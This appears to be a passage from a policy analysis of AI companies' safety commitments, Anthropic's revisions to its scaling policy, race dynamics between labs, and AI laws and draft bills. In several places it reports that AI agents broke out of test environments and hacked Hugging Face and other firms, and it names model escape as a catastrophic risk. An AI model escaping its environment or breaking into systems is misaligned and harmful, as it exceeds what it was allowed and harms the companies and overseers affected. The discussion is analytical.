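An AI company that judges its own models has the same conflict of interest as a government that declares its own emergency, except that the company loses money when the trigger fires. Karnofsky described an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would bring little public benefit. He felt similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished the people assessing the models were not in that position.

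Pressure of this kind can change a result without anyone lying. Suppose a model is close to a threshold, and each of five defensible ways to analyse the data has an even chance of putting it above the threshold. If the results are independent, a company that acts only when all five are above the threshold will act one time in 32, while a company that acts when at least one is above it will act 31 times in 32. Real analyses of the same data tend to agree more than this, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the threshold was 2.

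A company can also change the required response. Anthropic's log of changes contains two examples from the two months before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025. On 31 March the company dropped a commitment to define its tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

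Anthropic justified the second change by saying that the danger it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. This argument is sensible and may well have been the real reason. But the company made it when the old wording was about to apply, so outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

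Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty. A bad finding in a Risk Report no longer leads automatically to a pause, so the report's writers have less reason to understate the risk. This should reduce the pressure on them but not remove it, because an alarming report could still frighten customers, investors and regulators. Another remedy would be to keep the penalty but have someone who doesn't bear it make the judgement, as the World Bank did with its pandemic insurance.

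### Promises that depend on rivals

The designers of these commitments expected competition to make them hard to keep. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. It therefore proposed an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

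METR intended the clause to be painful to use. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to say that the danger of catastrophe was immediate and that its own models contributed to that danger. METR also wanted the developer to keep pressing for limits on everyone, including itself.

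Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed too much, because it required a company to announce an immediate danger that its tests may be unable to confirm. He expects that a company invoking the clause today would cause little alarm, and that its rivals would conclude they could drop such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

The clauses in company policies are easier to use. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but it could still lower its safeguards nearly to that level. Google DeepMind can also consider rivals' models when it decides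 on a release.

Anthropic's current policy works the other way round, by listing the situations in which rivals' behaviour would make it do more:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while the lead lasts |
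| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises apply only when there is good evidence about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge. Its old policy required more safeguards when a model's abilities were in doubt, but the new clauses don't oblige it to delay when the evidence about rivals is in doubt. The second promise also lapses if even one rival is careless. If there were four rivals and each had an independent 70% chance of showing that it had contained the risk, the chance that all four would do so would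 be only 24%.

### Two labs that can't see each other's warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives two reasons why clear evidence of danger might not get labs that are waiting for each other to all act at once. The model has two competing labs, each with an early-warning system whose readings the other can't see. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

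The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on where it started as well as on present conditions. Both labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a level of risk as their threshold for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action.

An example with invented numbers shows how a trap like this can arise. Suppose each of two labs would lose 100 in a catastrophe and 10 by running a safety project. One project halves the risk and two remove it. A lab that runs a project alone also falls behind and loses another 30. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if neither lab runs a project.

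If its rival is already running a project, a lab that starts a second one gives up 10 and saves 50 × p, so starting is worthwhile when the risk, p, is above 20%. If the rival is doing nothing, the lab gives up 40 in total and saves the same 50 × p, so starting is worthwhile only when p is above 80%. Between 20% and 80%, each lab will act only if it expects the other to. Labs that begin by racing therefore keep racing until the risk passes 80%, although both would be better off acting together once it passes 10%.

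In this example, if both labs credibly promised to act at, say, 30%, each could do so because it could count on the other. A private promise would not help, and neither would one that a lab could withdraw when the reading reached 29%.

The ICML paper's second result concerns the evidence a lab shows a rival it wants to slow down. The lab has a reason to show only its most alarming results, and the rival knows this. Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, and a test detects a real danger 90% of the time but gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result on one test that both labs chose in advance raises the probability of danger to 67%. If the lab instead runs ten such tests and reveals only a positive one, the probability rises only to about 22%, because a harmless model would test positive on at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time.

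The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. That is a problem for AI research, where Anthropic has redacted much of the best evidence. It also supports agreeing beforehand which test results count, so that a lab can't choose its most frightening one. But more openness is not always safer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which analyses an earlier model, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities increases the danger in one way and reduces it in another.

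The ICML results depend on the assumptions that there are two labs, safety work is costly to the lab that does it, each lab cares about its position, and evidence stays private unless a lab discloses it. In reality there are more than two labs, which probably makes it harder for them to rely on one another. But outside evaluators such as METR can see some of the private evidence, and some warnings are public, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

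*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months. A common rule limiting the share of effort that goes into research would stretch this to 69 months. One lab's restraint does not slow the race at all, because the others gain as much from speeding up as before. This supports both Karnofsky's view that pausing alone achieves little and his critics' view that companies should be pressing much harder for a common rule.

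*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether human participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development because of the level of risk, their own appetite for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the choice. If company leaders behave the same way, a commitment is most likely to fail at a company that is losing the race.

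*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a serious accident would not change a race between AI developers unless it also changed what they stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for the harm. An accident could even speed the race up, if each developer believed its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The events of 2026 fit this only in part. After AI agents broke out of their test environments, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks. The accidents therefore had an effect without any new law, but the pause was short, and a company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by starting one.

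### What AI laws set off

Unlike these promises, a law applies to rivals too, and a company can't repeal it. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it argued that without such a law, labs might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The existing laws solve this problem for disclosure but do much less to make anyone stop.

| Law or proposal | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
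| California's SB 53 | The amount of computing used in training, with extra duties for companies with high revenue | Published frameworks and reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Similar duties, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | The amount of computing, or a decision by the European Commission | Tests, measures to reduce risk and reports of serious incidents; the Commission can restrict a model's sale |
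| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | The US Commerce Department may ask a court to block the model |

None of the three laws in force or enacted has a trigger tied to a dangerous capability. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it only after negotiating a text much closer to California's, which contains no such ban.

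SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. But the developer can withdraw a commitment by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, so the duty to follow the framework may not apply to its better-known policy.

The European Commission has stronger powers, but an accident prompted it to consider using them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, after their agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The computing threshold had already brought the companies' models under the law, but crossing the threshold did not lead to an investigation.

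The law may not cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the AI Act's scope, and some argue that tests of this kind fall under a research exemption. The duty to report is also uncertain. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that its guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and that the accompanying code of practice is voluntary.

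Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) notes that the companies had disclosed these incidents themselves. As with omicron, if investigations fall mainly on those that report, others will have a reason to look less carefully. The Commission should still investigate a break-in at a real company, but it could reduce this problem by penalising concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

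### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a model could be blocked under the bill only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

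The department would then have to persuade a federal court. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

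Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The Act would license evaluators and set standards for them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Both would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim prefers the provisions in Anthropic's draft on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

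As a trigger, the draft would give few false alarms and very little lead time. If a court took "imminent" to mean at least an even chance of catastrophe, the government could block a model only when the probability reached 50%, which is fifty times the break-even probability of 1% in the basic cost-loss example. The draft also reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's old policy by requiring the government to show that a model is about to cause a disaster. Nobody could have shown that for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the government could not have blocked it even if Anthropic had released it without stricter safeguards.

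There is a good argument for involving a court, since officials who can block a model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a company they dislike. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. A judge would also make the government's evidence easier to challenge than it was in the NSA's private dealings with the labs. But Congress could keep the judge and lower the standard, for example to a credible risk that the developer can't rule out.

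TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

### Honest revision or broken promise?

Anthropic could change its policy without asking any court or legislature. Whether it was right to do so in February 2026 depends partly on what it had promised. Defenders of the change point out that every version of the policy allowed for revision, and that the original idea included an escape clause. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal, since he hoped the commitments would lead to regulation. He says he always regarded the first policy as a draft, and would have pushed for a much less ambitious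 one if he had known people would treat later changes as dishonourable.

On this view, people should ask whether a revision improves the policy rather than assume from the start that a looser policy is a betrayal, because a company that fears being called a liar will keep rules that don't work. Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, noting that he first pressed for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year.

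Critics reply that the right to revise the details does not include the right to remove the central promise. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published a post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, which described labs committing to stop scaling at particular capabilities and to resume only once they met safety targets. People who read this, or heard the same from staff, could reasonably believe the company had bound itself. Some critics say people chose jobs on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of who relied on it.

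Habryka raises a more basic objection, that if Anthropic's leadership can rewrite the policy when it no longer thinks a pause is wise, then a pause always depended on the leadership's opinion. He thinks the company should have said so from the start and called the document a statement of its present intentions.

Both sides are partly right. Announcing the change early was better than ignoring the policy later. But a commitment is meant to constrain a company when it would prefer to do something else. If the company withdraws the commitment as soon as it expects to be in that position, the commitment never constrains it, and rivals who foresee the withdrawal have no reason to rely on the commitment even while it is in force.

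Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards when its policy required them. It has also added reports on its internal models and new thresholds. But the three changes it made as an obligation approached, in March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026, all made that obligation less demanding. If the company were only learning from experience, some of these changes should have made the obligation more demanding.

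A notice period would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. Anthropic now promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice at all. It could apply stricter rules at once and delay looser ones by six months. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it could no longer relax a standard eight days before releasing a model that had to meet it. However, a needlessly strict rule would also last six months longer, and Karnofsky thought the old policy was distorting the company's work every day.
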